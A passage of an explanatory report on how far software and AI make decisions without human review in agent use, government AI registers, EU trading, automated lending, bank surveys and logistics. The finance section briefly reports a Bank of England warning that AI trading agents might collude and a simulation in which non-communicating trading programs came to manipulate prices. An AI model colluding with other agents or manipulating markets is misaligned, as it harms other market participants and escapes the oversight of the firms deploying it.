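The biggest limitation for claims about finance, logistics and health care is that software engineering accounted for nearly half of all the tool calls, and no other field for more than a few per cent. Code is also unusually easy to check, because a programmer can run it. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in medicine or finance may take much more effort, so people may develop different habits of supervision there. Claude rated groups of similar calls for autonomy and risk on scales from 1 to 10. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7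 for autonomy, and retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2, but Anthropic could not tell whether any of the trades were real.

The data come from one provider and end in early 2026, months before OpenAI launched its dots. The study measured whether people were involved, not whether they caught mistakes. It therefore gives only limited support to Anthropic's recommendation that governments should not require approval of every action. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an obvious interest in that recommendation.

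### Who makes which decisions

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), used decisions as its unit of analysis, covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, separated planning (what to do and what counts as finished) from execution (which files to change and what code to write), and attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

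The user's overall share of decisions would depend on how finely the model divided the work. Suppose the user made 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions. In a session with 10 planning decisions and 90 execution decisions, the user would have made 25 of the 100 decisions. With 50 of each, the user would have made 45. The study avoids this problem by reporting the two kinds separately.

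A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt from the user set off around 10 actions. A company could accurately say either that a person was involved in every turn or that a person gave only about four instructions for 40 actions, depending on which suits its argument. The study leaves out non-interactive use, in which software runs the agent without a user typing prompts. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity, and it is where one would most expect agents to work unsupervised.

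### The US inventory of AI uses

Governments publish registers of their own AI systems, which outsiders can read without a company's permission. In the United States, federal agencies must list their AI uses every year. For 2024, OMB's form included almost exactly this report's question, whether the AI could carry out a decision or action "without direct human involvement" that could significantly affect rights or safety. But agencies had to answer it only for uses that they had classed as affecting rights or safety. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), there were 351 such uses, or 16.5% of the inventory. The question also covered what a system could do, not how often it did it, so a system that settled ten cases a year and one that settled a million would each produce one "yes".

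OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) no longer includes a field for whether an AI system makes decisions without human oversight. For deployed uses that an agency considers "high-impact", the form now has questions about matters such as operator training, appeals and whether there is a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. An agency could answer yes to all three about a system that decides every case without human involvement. The "high-impact" label doesn't show whether a human oversees the system either, because OMB told agencies to judge a system's impact regardless of human oversight, according to FedScoop, a news site on government technology.

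Agencies often leave even these fields blank. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about managing risk. In AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a recount of the government's file, only 37 of the 445 high-impact uses have an established fail-safe on record, and 317 have no answer. These counts overstate the neglect, because the 445 include uses that agencies have not yet deployed and do not have to report on. AI Analytics also points out that a blank is not a "no", since an agency may have a fail-safe that it did not report.

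The high-impact category has become narrower. In 2024 a system qualified if it could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, but in 2025 its output had to be the "principal basis" for one. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that agencies had downgraded, including a system that helps FBI field offices sort threats. Agencies justified over half of these downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier rules, says in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that it "can be really hard to tell" whether a system meets this test, and that it would be easier to establish whether the system is part of the decision-making process at all. An agency whose staff nearly always follow a score can say that the staff decide, as SCHUFA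 did with its credit scores, and so keep the system out of the category with the most detailed reporting.

The headline total of 3,611 uses is a poor measure of how much decision-making AI does. AI Analytics counted only 1,040 of them as deployed and 314 as already retired. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from reporting, and other agencies can group common office uses, such as sorting incoming email, in their reports. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 in a year, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that this reflected broader reporting, including research projects, rather than a major change in use. Inventories have also contained errors, and after an earlier review of those from 23 civilian agencies, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that 15 agencies add missing information and bring their data into line with the guidance.

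### The UK's transparency records

Britain's register records human involvement more directly. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), public bodies describe tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. Each record has fields for human decisions and review, how often and on what scale the organisation uses the tool, staff training, and appeals. The government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to take part, and it encourages other public bodies to do so.

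The official guidance illustrates these fields with a fictional council that uses software to allocate secondary school places to about 3,000 children a year. Admissions staff "sense check" the allocations, schools can review them, officers can override them, and a director approves the final list. The example describes the allocations as decisions made by the automated process in one field and as recommendations in another, so a researcher could count about 3,000 automated decisions a year or none, depending on which field they used.

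The council also tracks how many allocations its officers override and how many appeals succeed, but the example doesn't include those figures. The guidance lets each organisation choose which performance measures to report, and suggests about 150 words for the whole explanation of how the tool fits into decision-making. A reader can learn that somebody checks the list, but not how long that person spends on it. The same record could support an estimate of how much the software decides alone if it also gave the number of cases that staff examined individually, the number they changed, and the number of changes that proved right.

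## Automated decisions in finance

Investment firms in the European Union must report whether a person or a computer algorithm was responsible for a particular decision to buy or sell. Neither the American inventory nor the British register records this. Lawmakers wanted the information so that regulators could trace market abuse to its source. Software now sets the details of most professional orders, and at least one large lender makes nine in ten of its loans without staff involvement. Yet hardly any financial firms report having "autonomous" AI agents when regulators ask about them.

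### Software that places orders

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order "with limited or no human intervention". *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a guide by the law firm Macfarlanes, lists the main parameters as whether to place the order, its timing, price or quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes software that only routes orders to an exchange, confirms them or processes completed trades.

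The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, issued guidance on algorithmic trading in February 2026. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the guidance treats trading as algorithmic even if a human intervenes before the order goes out, because the algorithm may still have set the order's parameters. The text of the guidance, which RegAlert reproduces, excludes algorithms that only tell a trader about an opportunity, as long as no algorithm executes the order either.

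Suppose a fund manager decides to buy 100,000 shares and passes the order to software, which splits it into 2,000 orders of 50 shares and decides when and at what price to place each one. *RTS 6* (2015), a draft of the detailed EU rules, distinguishes between these two roles. An investment decision algorithm determines which assets to buy or sell, while an order execution algorithm generates and submits orders once that decision exists. The reports that firms send to regulators also separate the two roles.

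| Arrangement | Responsible for the investment decision | Responsible for execution | Algorithmic trading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alerts a trader, who decides and types in the order | Person | Person | No |
| A manager decides to buy, and software splits up the order | Person | Algorithm | Yes |
| Software chooses what to buy and how much, and a trader places the order by hand | Algorithm | Person | Yes, on ESMA's reading |
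| A market-making program offers to buy and sell the same share all day | Algorithm | Algorithm | Yes |

The reporting standard, as reproduced by Lexaris, states that "persons or computer algorithms which make investment decisions may be responsible for market abuse". EU lawmakers therefore accepted that an algorithm can make a decision, but they took no position on whether software can bear blame. Investigators can use the code identifying an algorithm in a report to find the program they need to examine, and the firm that used the program is accountable for it.

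The codes in firms' reports do not always show where software was used. According to ESMA (2020), a firm that sends an order through another firm's algorithm must name the person or algorithm in its own organisation that was mainly responsible for using the other firm's algorithm. Its report can therefore contain a trader's code even though the other firm's algorithm chose the times and prices.

### How much trading is algorithmic

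In its February briefing, ESMA described professional trading without algorithms as now the exception. It concluded that most firms licensed to trade with their own money probably trade algorithmically. According to CMS, however, many firms that invest for clients have no direct connection to an exchange and so may fall outside the related rules.

A percentage would sound more precise but could easily mislead. Finextra's *Don't be fooled by statistics*, an industry blog post from before the reporting rules applied, predicted that close to 100% of share trades would carry an algorithmic label, because one algorithmic order is enough to label the whole trade. If algorithms place a share *a* of all orders, and buyers and sellers meet at random, then

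share of trades with an algorithm on at least one side = 1 − (1 − *a*)²

share of trades with an algorithm on both sides = *a*²

If algorithms place 80% of the orders on each side of the market and orders are matched at random, an algorithm takes part in 96% of trades, but only 64% have algorithms on both sides. Neither figure measures how often software made the investment decision, because both include trades in which an execution algorithm was working for a human manager.

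### Limits in place of approvals

Approving each of the fund manager's 2,000 orders would take a trader a whole trading day, at a rate of about one every 15 seconds. EU rules instead focus on limits that people set in advance. Firms must limit order sizes, the number of messages and repeated automatic execution, and must have price collars, which reject orders too far from the market price. Price collars are meant to stop orders like those in *Quoine v B2C2*, where software traded at about 250 times the going rate.

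The limits come in two forms. A hard block is automatic, with one program stopping another's order without human involvement. A soft block alerts a trader, who judges the order before it goes out. Hard blocks are compulsory, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones too. Firms must also test that their systems can handle twice the previous six months' volume of messages or trades. When they rent an algorithm from a supplier, they must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

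On paper, this is a good deal of oversight, though almost none of it is case-by-case review. Oversight may be weaker in practice, since a 2022 exercise by European regulators found that firms applied the controls differently and not always robustly. Learned systems are even harder to supervise, because ESMA expects trading algorithms to be explainable and CMS points out that many AI tools may not be. The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk but does not currently class trading software that way.

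### Loans made without staff

A lender that wants software to decide most applications can use two cut-offs instead of one. The software confirms the applicant's identity and income, calculates the risk of default, and then approves anyone below, say, 8% and refuses anyone above 14%. It refers everyone in between to staff, along with applicants whose details it could not confirm. Managers can increase the amount of human review by setting the cut-offs further apart.

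Suppose a lender receives 10,000 loan applications. Its software approves 4,000, refuses 4,000 and refers 2,000 to staff, who approve 400. The lender makes 4,400 loans, 91% of them without staff involvement, and software alone decides 80% of the applications. If staff also reconsidered every refusal from scratch and confirmed them all, software alone would decide only 40% of the applications, but the share of loans made without staff involvement would still be 91%.

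The best-known figure in this field comes from Upstart, an American company whose AI models assess borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions. In its results for 2025, Upstart (2026) reported that 91% of loans were "fully automated", meaning that they went from start to finish "with no human involvement required by the Company". Several features of this definition affect what the figure means.

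- It counts only loans that borrowers received. Upstart reports that 19.4% of the requests it considered legitimate led to a loan, which implies about 7.7 million requests in the year and 6.2 million that led to nothing. Some of those people presumably failed to qualify and others turned down their offer.
- It concerns people whom Upstart itself requires to take part. A partner bank's employee who looked at a file would not make a loan count as manual.
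- A personal loan has to be automatic up to the payment of the money. A car loan or a home-equity credit line has to be automatic only up to approval, because some local rules require a person to act before the money is paid.
- A small emergency loan counts as much as a large home-equity line. The average loan was about $7,350, and Upstart does not state what share of the money it lent automatically.

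Stopping the count at approval is reasonable for studying who decides a case, since the decision to lend has been made by then. Leaving out refusals is a bigger gap, because refused applicants are the most likely to want a human to look again, and the 91% figure doesn't measure how many refusals a human saw.

The share of loans that were fully automated was also 91% in 2024, but the number of loans then rose from 697,092 to 1,497,149, so the number of fully automated loans grew from roughly 634,000 to 1.36 million. The company's workforce grew by 18% over the same year.

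According to Pape (2026), in *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?*, partner banks have mostly been the lenders of record for Upstart's loans until now, but the company plans for its own national bank to become the main originator. The arrangement with partner banks resembles the one in the SCHUFA case, where one company did the calculating and another did the lending. Under the planned arrangement, an applicant could no longer be sent from one company to the other for an explanation.

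Upstart's business is automated lending, so it has an incentive to advertise a high figure to investors. The results show that a lender can make more than a million loans a year without its staff having to take part. Only surveys are available on how common this is among ordinary banks.

### What British firms told their regulators

In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, published their fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). As DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) reports, 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire with its detailed questions on AI agents. Those 105 reported the following uses:

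- 80% used agents to support decisions.
- 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules.
- 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy", which need human approval for certain actions.
- 2% had agents with "broad autonomy", which can start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement.

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a firm can have several kinds of agent. If all 105 firms answered, the 2% is two firms. Even in a random sample of that size, two positive answers would be compatible with a true share anywhere from well under 1% to nearly 7%, and this sample was not random. The regulators presented the results as evidence about the firms that took part.

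No more than 9% of firms used agents, or expected to within a year, for any of the most sensitive activities, such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades by itself.

These answers are about agents, and much of the software that decides cases in finance is not usually called an agent. For example, a credit-scoring model with a cut-off does the same calculation for every applicant and then stops. A lender could approve nearly all its loans this way and truthfully report that it has no autonomous agents.

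In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 118 firms reported on the separate purposes for which they used AI. Some degree of automated decision-making occurred in 55% of these uses, and fully autonomous decision-making in only 2%. The report also gives a figure of 24% for "semi-autonomous" uses, but it is unclear from the wording whether this is a share of all uses or of the 55%, which would make it 13% of the total.

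"Semi-autonomous" meant that the system could make a range of decisions by itself but left critical or ambiguous ones to people. The lender with two cut-offs fits this definition. Its software decided 8,000 of 10,000 applications without human review, but because it referred the rest, it would not have counted among the 2% classed as fully autonomous. A low figure for full autonomy is therefore compatible with a very large number of unreviewed decisions.

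Both surveys report 2%, but the earlier figure is a share of uses and the later one a share of firms, so they don't show that autonomy stayed the same over the two years. The two measures can differ as widely as they did for the hypothetical lender with 20 AI systems. The later question also covered only agents, and different firms replied. The regulators warned against direct comparisons even for the simplest question, whether a firm uses AI at all, for which the share rose from 75% to 86%.

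### Surveys with higher figures

Other surveys from 2026 produced larger numbers. In June and July, the research business FT Longitude surveyed 300 banking executives in 31 countries. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software to banks, sponsored the survey. According to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026), 10% said that AI already made autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale in their banks, and 76% expected it to within five years.

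*Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 299 of the 300 banks in the sample used AI somewhere in this work, counting older predictive models as well as language models. Thirty reported autonomous decisions, but that number depends heavily on what each executive understood by "autonomous" and "at scale". An executive whose bank approves credit cards automatically might call that autonomous AI or an ordinary system that has been running for years. The 76% is the executives' forecast, and their suppliers have an interest in it being right. When the executives explained what held them back, 79% mentioned a lack of trust in the quality of their data and 77% mentioned regulation.

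The same executives reported weak supervision of their existing systems. 42% said their institutions had no "kill switches" for models that cross preset boundaries. EU law, by contrast, requires trading firms to be able to halt their algorithms. On average, 20% of the banks' models ran outside formal governance. Executives may not know their own systems well, and the survey's sponsors sell products for governing AI, but the answers reflect poorly on the executives who gave them, which makes exaggeration less likely.

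In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found that 62% of financial services firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. Together, these figures imply that about 58% of all financial services firms give AI agents autonomy, compared with the British regulators' figure of 2%. The 58% figure is hard to rely on because CIO Dive's account doesn't define autonomy or name a sponsor.

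A broad definition of "autonomy" could explain most of the difference between the two surveys. In the British survey, 46% of firms had agents that act within set rules. Adding the firms with conditional or broad autonomy brings the total to between 46% and 70%, depending on how far the groups overlap. So 58% is about what one would expect if "autonomy" meant that an agent can take at least some actions without asking first.

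The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 financial institutions, AI vendors and regulators in 151 jurisdictions for its *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). According to *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, the survey found that over half of financial firms were experimenting with AI agents and about 21% had gone beyond the pilot stage. Burges Salmon thinks these were mostly young technology companies, whose products have regulatory rules and risk limits built in.

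### Common algorithms and rare autonomy

Put together, the figures look contradictory.

| Source | What it counts | What qualifies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS, on ESMA's briefing | Professional trading | An algorithm sets any detail of an order | All but the exception |
| Upstart, 2025 | Loans made by one company | No human involvement that the company requires | 91% |
| CIO Dive, on the Cloud Security Alliance | Financial firms | Agents with "autonomy", undefined | About 58% |
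| EconoTimes, on FT Longitude | Bank executives | Autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale | 10% |
| DIGIT, on the 2026 British survey | Firms that completed the full survey | Agents with broad autonomy | 2% |
| Bank of England, 2024 survey | AI uses | Fully autonomous decision-making | 2% |

Trading algorithms need not be AI. For example, a program that buys 50 shares every 15 seconds follows a rule that somebody wrote. But some trading programs are learned systems, and ESMA refers to the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading.

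The survey's wording matters more. British regulators described broad autonomy as the ability to start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement. EU law describes algorithmic trading as software determining orders with limited or no human intervention. These descriptions are nearly the same, and a market-making program fits both. ESMA also defines a trading strategy as decision logic that "autonomously" pursues a defined objective. If every firm with such a program had counted it as an AI agent, the British figure could well have been higher than 2%. Firms presumably took "agent" to mean the newer systems built on language models, and their answers are believable for those systems.

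In practice, the two groups of systems differ in how much they are authorized to do. A market-making program can trade only certain assets, within fixed limits on price and size, and it cannot decide to open an account or write to a client. A language-model agent with access to a bank's systems might do all of these, so nobody can list its possible actions in advance and put a hard block on the bad ones. Banks have let software make millions of narrow decisions while keeping people involved in broad ones. The four investment firms that say AI does not decide on their trades very probably still use algorithms to execute them.

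People don't review individual trading orders, or most loans at a lender like Upstart, but they do set the limits, and in trading the law requires them to be able to stop the system. *The Mills Review*, the FCA's review of the future of AI, forecasts a change in this pattern and describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

### Many decisions at once

Limits on a single program do little to control the combined effect of many programs. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and how they interact. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, believes that AI agents have so far seen only limited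 use in the system's most important functions. The committee wants safeguards to grow along with the authority that firms give to agents.

One concern is that AI agents could move savings too quickly for a bank to respond. A bank might hold £10 billion in deposits when a rival starts to offer a better rate. If savers with 5% of the money switch over ten weeks, the bank loses £50 million a week and has time to raise its own rate or borrow. If those savers all have agents that compare rates every hour, the whole £500 million could leave in an afternoon. A person who reviewed the transfers one at a time would approve each of them, because each agent would be doing what its owner wanted and the danger lies only in the total and the speed.

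Trading programs could cause similar trouble by responding to the same signals at the same moment. Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, warned earlier in November that AI trading agents could amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Hall also said the agents might collude. The summary on 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs that never communicated could gradually come to manipulate prices by reacting to one another's moves. A simulation does not show that this happens in real markets. If it did happen there, the reporting codes would identify each program, but an investigator might find no order that looked improper and no person who had intended the result.

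Decisions at separate firms can also go wrong together because the firms share suppliers. In the British survey, outside companies provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as most important, and three providers accounted for 79% of the reported relationships for cloud services and computing power. Only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of the outside systems they used, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. A faulty update could therefore change decisions at many firms on the same day, and few of them would be well placed to identify the cause.

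Some institutions have restricted outside AI agents' access to customer accounts, and the committee considers it unsettled who should pay when an automated transaction goes wrong. Business Quarter reports that when customers use their own agents, firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. EU trading firms already record the algorithm responsible for a trade, but a household has no compliance department, and its agent may act on a loosely worded instruction.

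The Bank is studying how such systems behave together through Project Logos, a joint project with the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. The project places AI agents in simulated markets as portfolio managers, so researchers can watch many of them sell at once without anyone losing money.

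## Automated decisions in logistics

In logistics, software orders stock, assigns work to couriers and drives some trucks. The industry does not seem to have a regular official survey of autonomy like the Bank of England's in finance, so most of the evidence comes from companies, official investigations and software vendors. A company can count its own automated decisions exactly, but it chooses which counts to publish. An investigator can establish facts that a firm would prefer to keep private, though only about that firm. Vendors mostly publish figures on savings, which don't measure oversight.

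| Decision | What the software settles | What people set beforehand | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restocking a warehouse | How many units to order | The balance between empty shelves and unsold stock | Buyers, if the company lets them |
| Buying supplies | Price and terms | Budget and needs | The supplier, who can refuse |
| Offering a courier a job | Who gets it and often what it pays | The formulas for scores and pay | The courier, who can often decline, and the platform's staff |
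| Suspending a courier | Whether the account stays open | Rules and minimum ratings | The platform's staff, often only after a complaint |
| Driving a truck | Speed, lane and braking | The route and permitted conditions | An observer if there is one, and remote staff to a limited extent |

### Turning demand into an order

Older stock-ordering software forecasts demand, then uses a formula to calculate a target stock level and orders enough to reach it. In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) described a system at Amazon in which a trained neural network calculates the order quantity directly from the data, without first setting a target stock level.

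For each product, the network receives past demand, the stock on hand, earlier orders that have not arrived, the price and cost, the time to the next public holiday and the number of visits to the product's web page. It outputs a number, which the software multiplies by the product's average recent demand to get the order size. If the output is 1.5 for a kettle that has been selling 40 a week, the order is 60. This scaling lets one network handle both bestsellers and products that rarely sell.

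The researchers trained the network on a reward equal to the money coming in minus the money going out:

reward = price × units sold − unit cost × units ordered

Suppose a kettle sells for £50 and costs £30. If ten are in stock, 14 customers want one and the network orders eight more, the week's reward is 50 × 10 − 30 × 8, or £260. Ordering the eight kettles reduces this week's reward but can raise later ones, and training maximises the total over many weeks.

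Delivery times matter because the researchers trained the network in a simulation that replayed past demand and prices with realistic delays. If a simulated delivery arrived after the shelf was empty, the shop lost sales and the reward fell. The training procedure calculated how a small change to each parameter would have altered the total reward, then adjusted the parameters to increase it. The researchers also corrected the sales records, which understate demand when a product has sold out. For example, if 200 people viewed a sold-out kettle and 5% of viewers normally buy, the researchers added ten units to that week's demand.

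Madeka and colleagues then ran a real trial over 26 weeks, randomly assigning 10,000 products to either the network or the company's existing system, which used a target formula. The network reduced inventory by about 12%, give or take six percentage points, with no statistically significant change in revenue. This is good evidence that the network was the better program. But the trial compared two programs, so it does not show how either would have done against a human buyer, and the paper does not report how often buyers changed the orders.

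### A million stocks to replenish

Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepStock* that since October 2025 a single learned policy has managed replenishment for every product that the Chinese company Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, its online shopping site. Alibaba keeps over 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses, which makes more than a million combinations of product and warehouse.

Alibaba's network does set a target, and the software orders the difference:

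order = target − (stock on hand + stock on its way), or zero if that is negative

The network produces five weights, which the software uses to calculate the target. It multiplies four of them by short-term and longer-term figures for past and forecast demand, then adds the results to the fifth. Suppose past demand for a shampoo is 40 bottles a day over the short term and 30 over the longer term, the corresponding forecasts are 50 and 35, and the weights are 2, 1, 6, 2 and 10. The target is 80 + 30 + 300 + 70 + 10, or 490 bottles. With 200 in the warehouse and 150 on the way, the software orders 140. If the supplier became slower, the network might raise the weight on the short-term forecast from 6 to 8, and the order would rise to 240.

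The fixed structure prevents obvious mistakes, such as a large order for a product that is already overstocked, and makes the result easier to interpret. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach at Amazon that builds known features of good ordering policies into the neural network.

People at Alibaba decide how to weigh empty shelves against the time stock sits in the warehouse. In one published test, they treated a one-point cut in the percentage of days ending with an empty shelf as worth about as much as a two-day cut in storage time. Managers enter their objectives in the company's operating system, which passes them on as reward weights. One such decision can affect a very large number of orders. Alibaba typically reviews each stock every four or seven days, which implies roughly 140,000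 to 250,000 individual decisions a day, including decisions to order nothing. At 30 seconds each, checking 200,000 of them would take more than 200 people eight hours.

In April 2025, Alibaba compared the policy with a simulation of its previous methods. By then, the policy covered all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. Under the policy, imported products were held in stock for about one day less and domestic products for about two days less, and products ran out about as often. The simulated comparison is weaker evidence than Amazon's randomised trial, but a company's own count is about the best evidence there is of how many products its software handles.

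### Whether buyers can overrule the software

The number of products managed by software does not show whether a buyer can change an order. Alibaba's buyers used to receive recommendations that they could ignore, but the company's earlier study, *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), describes a new system in which the recommendations are final. By November 2021 algorithms were replenishing more than half of Tmall's products, including all the slow-moving ones, according to Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*. Buyers still handled the bestsellers, the products with frequent promotions and conversations with suppliers. Xie and colleagues do not say whether buyers can still overrule the policy now that it covers everything.

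Under a programme called "hands off the wheel", Amazon moved forecasting, ordering and price negotiation to software. It discouraged managers from overruling the software but did not forbid it. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), managers could at first easily increase an order, for example when a brand told them about a coming advertising campaign. Later they had to justify any change and became reluctant to make one. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an extract from a book by Alex Kantrowitz, adds that senior managers set high targets for the share of staff actions to be fully automated. Some manual changes needed a senior manager's approval.

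These accounts rely heavily on former employees and describe Amazon as it was years ago. But they are consistent with the company's own descriptions. Amazon Science, its research website, describes a 2022 talk about a "hands-off-the-wheel" system that decides what to buy, how much to buy and where to put it. None of the accounts gives the share of orders that nobody reviews.

Buyers who have to justify changing an automated order, but not accepting it, have a good reason to accept it. That would be worrying in a loan office but may be sensible in a warehouse, because buyers also make mistakes. During China's Covid lockdowns, Alibaba's buyers placed larger orders than the algorithms did, yet their products sold out more often. Suppliers took longer to deliver large orders, and the algorithms had learned to allow for this.

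People can still have information that the software lacks. An Amazon director told Inside Retail (2025) that the company's forecasts for clear backpacks kept going wrong around the United States. The system had not accounted for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour, whose fans needed bags that stadiums would allow. A buyer who followed the news might have ordered more.

Newer ordering systems built on language models can involve more human review than these older ones. *Flowr* (2026) describes an agent for supermarket chains that drafts purchase orders for a supervisor to approve. The agent flags a product for closer review if confidence in the forecast is below 70%, no supplier has a reliability score above 80%, or demand jumps more than 40% above its four-week average. Such rules would probably have flagged the backpacks only after the rush had begun, since a forecast can be confident but wrong.

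### Negotiating with suppliers

Software also negotiates prices with suppliers. Walmart, the American supermarket chain, uses a chatbot made by the company Pactum for this. *Negotiating with a robot*, an article from the Dutch research institute CWI, explains that Walmart specifies its budget and needs, and the software then talks to people at the suppliers and closes deals. When the article was written, Walmart used the chatbot for things like office supplies and shopping carts, not for the goods on its shelves.

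Pactum said that its software negotiated with 2,000 suppliers simultaneously and saved Walmart 3% on average, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* reports automated negotiations for $1 billion of yearly spending at the shipping company Maersk and for over $7 billion at Walmart's international business. These totals show that the practice is well beyond a pilot, but they do not measure how much of the money software committed alone. A buyer might still sign the larger contracts, and "automated negotiation" can include online auctions as well as chatbots.

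Unlike a contract between two trading programs, each of these chatbot deals involves a person at the supplier who reads the terms and can refuse them. But that person has no duty to protect Walmart and is unlikely to object if the chatbot offers too much. Walmart's protection is the budget it set beforehand. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (July 2026) reported that agents were closing deals in large numbers while companies were still working out how much authority to give them.

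### Software as a manager

The kind of software that orders a retailer's stock can also cost a worker a day's pay. Researchers call the use of software to do or support a manager's tasks "algorithmic management". *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports the main international evidence, which comes from a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The survey covered more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States.

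The survey asked about 15 uses, which the OECD divides into three groups. Four concern instructions, such as allocating shifts or assigning clients to workers. Seven concern monitoring, such as tracking a worker's speed, location or tone in phone calls. The other four concern evaluation: setting targets, rewarding good work, punishing poor work and keeping a leaderboard.

According to New Stardom's *How Algorithms Are Quietly Taking Charge of Everyday Work*, 90% of American firms and 79% of European ones used at least some of this software. These figures include programs that suggest a rota for a manager to edit as well as programs that issue the rota themselves, so they do not measure how many firms let software manage people alone. The monitoring tools may only supply information. Managers also said that the software often improved the quality of their decisions, which suggests that many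 of them were still making some.

The managers worried about unclear accountability, difficulty in following the software's logic and poor protection of workers' health. A manager who can't follow the logic of a recommendation will find it hard to notice when it is wrong. The survey covers many industries besides logistics and reports the views of managers, not workers. It also found large differences between countries, with evaluation tools very common only in the United States, according to the OECD.

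### What EU law reserves for people

Management is most automated in app-based work. According to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), about 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire workers, assign jobs, set pay and dismiss workers.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 regulates these decisions according to how much harm they can do. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or any equally damaging decision. Software may still assign jobs and calculate pay, but the platform must explain how the system works. Workers can also ask for an explanation of a decision and have a person review it. Platforms may not use automated systems to process data on workers' emotional state, private conversations or what they do when not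 working. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the European Commission emphasised information, human review and the right to contest decisions.

On suspensions, the directive is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR, because it makes no exception for contracts or consent. It also requires that the people who oversee a platform's software have the authority to overrule it, and bars the platform from dismissing or disciplining them for doing so, which addresses a problem that Amazon's buyers faced. But requiring a human to make the decision does not guarantee that the human will think about it, as the Dutch rulings on Uber showed. The directive also does not cover warehouse workers whom a retailer employs in the ordinary way.

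Most couriers cannot yet rely on these rules in national law. Only four of the 27 member states met the 2 December 2026 deadline to adopt them (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before, and Haász also lists Lithuania (2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). In the other countries, workers still depend largely on the GDPR and older national laws.

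### The case of Foodinho

In 2021 Italy's data-protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million under the GDPR. Foodinho's software gave each rider a score, and riders with higher scores could book shifts before the others. The authority found that Foodinho had not properly explained the system to its riders and had no adequate procedure for them to get human intervention or contest a decision.

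In 2024 the authority fined Foodinho another €5 million in a case concerning the data of more than 35,000 riders. It had opened the investigation after a rider in Florence died in a road accident while making a delivery in 2022. The company's system then sent an automatic notice that it had deactivated the rider's account for breaking the terms and conditions. The authority found that Foodinho was still scoring riders and assigning orders automatically without the safeguards that the GDPR requires.

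Anyone who knew what had happened and read that message before it went out would have stopped it. The case is therefore unusually clear evidence that nobody checked one particular outcome, and a survey of managers could hardly provide such evidence. It can't show how common such messages are at other companies.

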